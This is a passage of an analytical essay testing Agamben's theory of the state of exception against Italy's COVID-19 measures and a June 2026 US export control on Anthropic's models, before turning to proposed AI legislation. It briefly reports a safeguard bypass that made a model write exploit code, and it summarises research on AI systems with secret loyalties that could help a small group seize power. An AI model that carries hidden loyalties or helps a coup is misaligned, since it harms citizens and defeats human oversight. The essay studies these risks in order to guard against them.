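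Roberto Esposito, another Italian theorist of biopolitics, disputed Agamben's view of the state and saw the emergency measures as a sign that public authority was breaking down, not as totalitarian control. *State of Exception? When Theory Meets Its Walls*, a rejoinder to Agamben on E-International Relations, develops this idea. It argues that the government resorted to exceptional measures because years of cuts had weakened the health system and left few other options, and that the state of exception marked the limit of sovereign power.

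Esposito was probably right about Italy in March 2020, but this weakens Agamben's argument less than it seems to, because a weak government can still acquire strong powers. Chancellor Brüning governed Germany by decree without a majority in parliament, and his weak position did not make the decrees less dangerous.

Esposito also shared some of Agamben's worries. In an interview with Christiaens and De Cauwer, *The Biopolitics of Immunity in Times of COVID-19*, he argued that every society needs some protection against threats to its health, but that beyond a certain threshold this protection destroys the communal life it is meant to preserve. He preferred lockdown to letting the virus spread until enough people were immune, which he called a form of eugenics. He agreed with Agamben that students lose a great deal when teaching goes online, but thought the comparison with fascism was "at least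 exaggerated".

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek challenged the assumption that people obeyed the restrictions only out of fear. He pointed out that keeping one's distance can also show respect and love for someone whose life one wants to protect. This is a good objection to *Clarifications*, where Agamben assumes that Italians stayed at home to save themselves. Many of them were young and had little to fear from the virus, and stayed at home partly for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

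Tim Christiaens, then writing a doctoral thesis on Agamben, gave the most useful early assessment in *Must Society be Defended from Agamben?* (2020). He answered Agamben's complaint about survival by arguing that people must be alive to enjoy anything else. On social bonds, he replied that the restrictions were temporary and that neighbours were already finding new ways to help each other. He thought Agamben's strongest argument was that governments tend to keep emergency powers after a crisis. He cited China's health codes, which graded people by their exposure to infection, and warned that officials might use such a system against dissidents. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom had planned to protest because they could not withdraw their savings.

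### Was the mistake in the theory?

Agamben's defenders say he never denied that the virus existed. Luzi, in *Marginal Notes on the Epidemic as Politics*, argues that the essays use official data to expose contradictions in the official story, and that they concern how governments managed the epidemic. Agamben likewise wrote in July 2021 that his earlier articles had not been primarily about the pandemic. Luzi also recalls how confused the authorities were in February 2020. The World Health Organization was warning against disproportionate measures, and Italy's main progressive party held a public aperitif in Milan to defy the fear of contagion.

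The context partly excuses the first article, since Agamben quoted a respectable scientific body and many others also underestimated the disease. But it does not excuse the words "supposed epidemic" and "invention", which are claims about the virus's spread. In May, after Istat, the national statistics office, had published alarming mortality figures, he still wrote of "the so-called pandemic". The philosopher Ronchi, in *Biopolitica del virus* (2020), thinks the press brutally simplified Agamben, but also notes how easily protesters who denied the pandemic adopted the theory's slogans.

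Luzi stresses that the essays are deeply consistent with Agamben's earlier work. If so, his theory probably led him into the error in one respect. Like Schmitt, Agamben often fails to distinguish an emergency from the decision to declare one. A theorist who kept the two separate would have checked how fast the infection was spreading before claiming that ministers had invented the emergency.

His use of "bare life" in *Clarifications* is a different kind of mistake, because it departs from his own theory. In *Homo Sacer*, bare life is life that power has left open to violence. In the essay, it is the biological survival that frightened citizens cling to and that governments are trying, perhaps too hard, to protect. Agamben applied the concept mainly to people the state had told to stay indoors, but its original meaning fits others better. Christiaens suggests that the politicians who were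 ready to sacrifice the weak for herd immunity were the ones abandoning the population, and he points out that workers, refugees and the homeless could not retreat to a home office.

### How deadly was the virus?

Agamben was badly wrong on this question. According to Istat's *Cause di morte in Italia* (2023), 746,324 people died in Italy in 2020, 108,496 (17%) more than the average for 2015–19. Some increase was to be expected because Italy's population is ageing, but the age-adjusted death rate still rose by 12%. Doctors attributed 78,673 deaths to COVID-19, and Istat suspects that they missed others in the first wave, when tests were scarce.

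The same data allow a fairly direct test of the comparison with flu. After adjustment for age, COVID-19 killed 10.1 people per 10,000 in 2020, whereas pneumonia and influenza together killed 2.0. COVID-19 killed that many even though the government had closed much of the country for two months to slow the virus. An earlier report, Istat and ISS's *Impact of Covid-19 epidemic on total mortality of resident population year 2020* (2021), found that deaths in Lombardy between March and May were 111% above the average for those months.

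The figures Agamben quoted should have worried him. If a tenth of Italy's 60 million people had caught the virus and 4% of them had needed intensive care, there would have been 240,000 patients for about 5,000 intensive care beds. The true share was lower, because many mild infections never reached a doctor, but even a tenth as many patients would have filled the beds several times over. Agamben found 4% reassuring because it suggested a low risk for each patient, but in a population with no immunity, that risk could still produce far more severe cases than hospitals could treat.

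He was right that the virus posed little threat to most of the people the government restricted. People aged 80 and over accounted for 76% of the excess deaths, and deaths among people under 50 fell, partly because fewer of them were on the roads. This is relevant to how governments should have distributed the burdens of lockdown, but it does not mean the epidemic was an invention.

### Did the prime minister rule by decree?

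Agamben's complaint about the legal form of the measures holds up better. Under the Italian constitution, the government can issue a decree-law, which takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament approves it within sixty days. The cabinet used decree-laws to authorize restrictions in general, but Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte then imposed many of the specific ones through his own decrees, which needed no vote. Wermuth, Finco and Martini (2023), in *A pandemia da Covid-19 e o “estado de exceção”*, note that parliament never approved most of the extreme measures.

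This looks a lot like what Agamben calls force-of-law, in which an executive order binds people as a statute would. In *A Question* he complained that the words of the prime minister and the head of civil protection had immediately become law, as people once said of the Führer's. The comparison is absurd for Conte, who left office in February 2021 after losing a coalition partner. But several lawyers made the same underlying complaint without the comparison.

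One of these challenges reached the Constitutional Court after a justice of the peace in Frosinone, near Rome, questioned the legal basis of a man's fine for leaving home in April 2020. In judgment 198 of 2021, the court upheld the decree-law of 25 March 2020, under which the police had fined him. It reasoned that parliament had not handed Conte its legislative power, because he was carrying out a decree-law that listed the restrictions he could impose and set time limits on them. So Agamben went too far when he wrote in *Biosecurity and politics* that the decrees were "devoid of any legality".

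However, the court declined to review the earlier decree-law of 23 February, because the fine did not depend on it. Agamben had attacked that decree in his first article. It allowed the authorities to adopt further measures that it did not specify, and Conte relied on it when he put the whole country into lockdown on 9 March. Parliament had approved it four days earlier without knowing that it would be used this way. Agamben's objection to its vagueness was a good one, and the court did not answer it.

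Another dispute concerned which constitutional right the lockdown restricted. Leghissa (2020), in *Politiche della spiritualità*, observes that the government gave priority to Article 16, which allows limits on movement for reasons of health or safety, over Article 13, which protects personal liberty and generally requires a judge's order. In 2022 the Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument about the compulsory isolation of infected people. It held that isolation restricted only their movement, because nobody physically forced them to stay at home. The distinction might seem too fine to a person facing prosecution for going outside, but the courts did address it. Agamben's claim that the jurists were silent was true, at most, of the first few weeks.

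### How long did it last?

The Italian cabinet declared the emergency under the civil protection code, which is better known for its use after earthquakes and floods, according to the legal journal *Questione Giustizia*. The first declaration was for six months. The government renewed it repeatedly and, as the code's two-year limit approached, passed a decree-law to extend the emergency further. The emergency ended on 31 March 2022, after twenty-six months.

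Agamben was right when he complained in July 2021 that the government "incessantly renewed" its measures. The later breach of the two-year limit supports his complaint, because it shows that a time limit in an ordinary statute offers little protection against a government that can amend the statute by decree. But he was wrong that certain freedoms had been annulled indefinitely. The government extended the pass to workplaces in October 2021 and dropped it for almost all purposes by May 2022, though visitors to hospitals and care homes needed one until the end of that year.

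His predictions about universities failed too. Much teaching stayed online in 2020–21, but students returned to lecture halls the following autumn, though they needed a green pass to enter. Italians were soon gathering again for politics and friendship. Agamben had treated the restrictions as the design of a new form of government, but Italy dropped most of them when the danger receded and people grew tired of them.

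Other countries differed widely. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world, asked country experts to record violations of democratic standards in 144 countries during the pandemic, including emergency measures without a time limit. They reported that in 2020 nine democracies committed major violations and 23 committed moderate ones, while 55 autocracies committed major or moderate violations. Most democracies therefore got through the first year without serious abuses. The figures do not measure how many governments kept their new powers after that.

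In 2022 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary let its pandemic emergency lapse only after declaring another over the war in Ukraine, which allowed it to keep governing by decree. This fits the pattern Agamben described in February 2020, in which one pretext replaces another, although the war, like the virus, was real. *State of Exception? When Theory Meets Its Walls* had already singled out Hungary in the first months of the pandemic, because Orbán had spent years weakening the institutions that could have stopped him. That explanation is better than Agamben's because it can explain why Italy's emergency ended and Hungary's did not.

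### Judging the danger and judging the powers

Agamben argued in his first article that the measures were disproportionate because the disease was mild. When Bergamo's hospitals filled up a few weeks later, many readers dismissed everything else he had written about decrees and time limits, although most of it did not depend on his view of the disease. A lawyer can assess whether a decree should authorize unspecified measures, whether parliament votes on them and when they expire without knowing the death rate. The Law Lords reasoned similarly in 2004, when they accepted that Britain faced a terrorist emergency but still rejected the detentions.

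Luzi makes the opposite mistake. He approvingly quotes Agamben's remark that governments had seized on the pandemic as a pretext, "whether real or simulated does not matter at this point". But it does matter for proportionality, because nobody can judge whether a two-month lockdown is excessive without estimating how many people would die if there were no lockdown. A critic who sets the epidemiology aside therefore cannot show that a government went too far.

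The philosopher Adinolfi (2021) asked Agamben for this kind of argument about the green pass. The pass would obviously let some people do things that others could not, he wrote, and the point was to discuss whether the reasons for it were appropriate, coherent and proportionate. In the winter of 2021–22 the Omicron variant spread rapidly among vaccinated people, which weakened the argument that the pass kept infection out of restaurants and offices. Yet Italy tightened the rules and made vaccination compulsory for everyone over 50. A critic could have used this evidence to argue that the restrictions had lost much of their justification, but would first have had to accept that the epidemic was real.

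## What does the theory offer for reasoning about AI emergencies?

Agamben's recent columns on AI do not mention emergency powers. *On artificial intelligence and natural stupidity* (12 October 2025) compares AI to the "separate intellect" of Averroes, a twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher who held that all humans share a single intellect outside their own minds. Averroes then had to explain how any individual thinks, and he answered that people reach the shared intellect through their own imagination. Agamben complains that nobody asks the same question about AI. In *Thought and imagination. More on artificial intelligence* (3 August 2026), he adds that people were ready to hand over their thinking to machines because they had already lost their imagination.

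Others have applied Agamben's theory of the exception to AI. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths, London, argued in *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) that data mining was changing how institutions govern people. A program finds patterns in people's behaviour that correlate with some outcome, such as crime or debt, and officials or companies act on the prediction, even if the person affected has broken no rule. McQuillan thinks such predictions have what Agamben calls force-of-law, and that legal protections such as privacy fail to constrain them.

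This describes some automated decisions well, but they are weak examples of the exception. Nobody suspends the law when a bank relies on a credit score, and courts can still apply it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that if lenders rely heavily on a score, producing it can itself count as an automated decision, which data protection law restricts.

McQuillan writes about AI as a means of governing people. In an AI emergency, by contrast, a government claims urgent powers because of a danger it attributes to AI systems. The United States had something close to one in June 2026.

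### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two AI models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

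Lutnick used an "is informed" letter rather than declaring an emergency. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without consulting the public first. The department had regularly sent these letters to chip companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but never one this broad.

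The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other power comes from a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of American allies.

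It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt to the company's servers and gets a reply, but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The government might reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

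Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define controlled technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for carrying out a cyberattack. This argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the model from giving them.

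Lutnick's letter did not address that question. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned officials about Fable and that the officials were also worried about Chinese access. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused.

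Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers, who could use the other models, while everyone else lost a useful tool.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes his letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on releases of "Mythos,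 Fable, and future models".

### Was this government by exception?

*The Captured Exception*, an essay that draws on Schmitt and Agamben, argues that it was. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. The scheme was voluntary, and the order disclaimed mandatory licensing. According to the essay, the government avoided a general rule so that it could decide each case as it liked, and then used a letter with force-of-law to decide one. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly describes the letter as the regime that the order had disclaimed.

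The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than these critics suggest. Its disclaimer provides only that nothing in the section on new models authorizes mandatory licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick therefore did not break or suspend the order, although a company reading it in early June could reasonably have expected the government to leave its models alone.

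Lutnick also did not claim to suspend any statute. He either applied the 2018 Act correctly or broke the law by reading it too broadly, and neither is what Agamben means by an exception. Johns's point about an excess of law at Guantánamo fits better, because Lutnick got his result by classifying a chatbot's reply as an export.

No court decided whether the letter was lawful, which gives Agamben's description some support. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public consultation and let judges overturn arbitrary decisions. *The Captured Exception* concludes that the government had ruled out a court challenge in advance. This is too strong, since federal courts have traditionally heard constitutional claims, and claims that an official exceeded his statutory powers, without relying on that Act.

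Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Agamben wrote that the status of acts committed during the Roman *iustitium* depended on what people decided afterwards. In this case nobody decided whether Lutnick had exceeded his powers, and a future secretary could send a similar letter to another company.

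The essay is more persuasive on the history of the power. An earlier export-control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. In 2018 Congress passed the present Act, which has no expiry date. An emergency measure thus became a normal technique of government, much as Agamben would predict, but this happened because an elected legislature voted for it, and the same legislature can amend it.

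The commitments Anthropic made to end the episode extend to future models and have no published end date, although the episode's length of only 18 days seems to count against calling it a permanent emergency. On 26 June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The government did not need a licensing requirement to influence that release, so counting only the days a formal control was in force understates its power.

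The concept of bare life does not help explain the case. Anthropic could publish its objections and negotiate with cabinet officials, and its customers could go to court. Its foreign employees lost access to a tool because of their nationality. That may have been unfair, but it did not allow anyone to attack them with impunity.

The most effective criticisms in *The Captured Exception* draw on Lon Fuller and don't depend on Agamben. Fuller, an American legal philosopher, held that rules must be general, public and possible to obey. The paper criticizes Lutnick's letter for naming one company, giving no specific reasons and setting a condition that Anthropic could meet only by shutting the models down.

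### Questions for a pending bill

Agamben and his critics suggest useful questions about any emergency measure: who declares the emergency, on what evidence, in what legal form and for how long, who loses legal standing, and who can review or end it. In June, one cabinet secretary made the decision in a private letter with no end date, on evidence he did not publish. Nobody lost legal standing, but the same secretary imposed and lifted the control.

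Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick many of these questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know whether less restricted models had the same capability, what criteria he would use to lift the control and who would make that decision. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation procedure in the 2018 Act. They requested answers by 26 June, but, according to *The Captured Exception*, no written justification appeared.

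Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which was before Congress in December 2026, would handle such cases differently. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer that month, the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, require approval before a company releases an advanced one, and let the government block dangerous models.

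This is better than the June letter on the first three questions. A designated regulator would decide, evaluations would supply evidence, and the power would come from a statute written for AI. Developers would know before a launch that they needed permission, whereas Anthropic lost Fable three days after releasing it.

Agamben could describe a permanent approval requirement as the exception becoming the rule, because it has no emergency to expire. But we also require approval for new medicines, and it would be odd to call that a state of exception. The practical danger is delay, because a model that needs approval stays off the market while officials do nothing. The regulator should therefore have to decide by a deadline and give written reasons for a refusal, which the developer should be able to appeal in court. Export-control law shows how easily Congress can create a power and exempt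 it from ordinary judicial review.

### Can the law control AI at all?

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, would expect such legislation to fail. He takes the term "a-legality" from the legal theorist Hans Lindahl, who uses it for acts the law cannot classify as legal or illegal. When a company copies books to train a model, a court can decide whether it infringed copyright. Veitch thinks the later decisions of an autonomous AI system cannot be classified this way, because the system is not a legal person, its makers no longer control its reasoning, and the threat of punishment does not motivate it. He concludes that AI is escaping the state as well as the law, in dictatorships as much as in democracies.

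Veitch describes a sovereign who finds that his power no longer works. This is nearly the reverse of Agamben's view, in which the sovereign suspends the law and keeps his power over people. If Veitch is right, it doesn't matter who may declare an AI emergency, because the declaration would have no effect.

But the law already deals with harmful things that are not legal persons. A dog cannot understand a fine, so courts fine the owner. The June episode also weakens Veitch's argument, since a single letter got Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models within hours. He has a better example in AI agents that run on blockchains, networks of computers that no single company controls, where officials may find nobody to send a letter to. The same is true of models whose weights anyone can download. Whether AI escapes the law therefore depends on where a system runs and whether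 anyone can stop it.

### Writing the powers in advance

Where officials can still act, they need to know what they are allowed to do. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for restricting AI models. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Such a process would have given Lutnick less reason to stretch a regulation about foreign military intelligence to cover a dispute about safeguards.

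American state constitutions show how emergency provisions can be too narrow for a new kind of emergency. During the Cold War, many states adopted provisions to keep government working after a nuclear attack. California's constitution lets the legislature provide for replacing its members if at least a fifth of either house is killed, missing or disabled, but only in a "war-caused or enemy-caused disaster". A similar disaster caused by an AI system that no enemy was directing might not qualify. Amending the clause to cover disasters of any origin would be easy now but very hard after a disaster had left the legislature unable to meet.

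Legal preparation can also limit how long emergency powers last. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting a president act alone after a terrorist attack only until Congress could vote. A simple majority could extend the emergency for about two months, but later extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a shrinking minority could end it. This design could also work for an AI emergency, but if AI systems act quickly, even a week of unilateral action might do lasting damage.

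Agamben would point to Weimar, where governments came to rely on the emergency powers in Article 48. This is a serious warning, because governments are tempted to use powers they already have. But the Reichstag never passed the intended limits on those powers, so Weimar is mainly evidence against granting emergency powers before setting their limits.

### Who has to obey?

Ackerman's scheme works only if soldiers and officials stop obeying a president whose powers have run out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of the Soviet coup, which collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers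 and officials, a small group could seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

The Forethought report identifies three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others believe to be safe. A few people could have exclusive access to AI especially useful for planning a coup, such as systems skilled in strategy or hacking. The proposed protections include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones.

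Agamben has no comparable account of obedience. Like Schmitt, he focuses on who decides on the exception and says little about how many people must carry out the decision. His claim that emergency rule can turn democracies into totalitarian states therefore leaves out one reason many attempts fail, which is that the people needed to carry them out can refuse. The Forethought argument accounts for this and identifies what to measure, namely how many people a leader needs and how easily they can refuse.

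But Agamben's own examples suggest that the need for human cooperation is often a poor safeguard. The Nazi camps had enough guards, and American officials staffed Guantánamo for years. Replacing people with obedient machines would matter most in cases like Moscow in 1991, where enough people were willing to refuse orders. The argument also depends on AI being able to replace these people, including whoever guards the data centres.

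Withholding a dangerous AI model from the public in an emergency may prevent cyberattacks, but if the government keeps using the model, officials gain the exclusive access that the Forethought report warns about. A law that lets the government block a model should therefore also restrict the government's own use of it, and give Congress and the courts enough access to check that the government complies.
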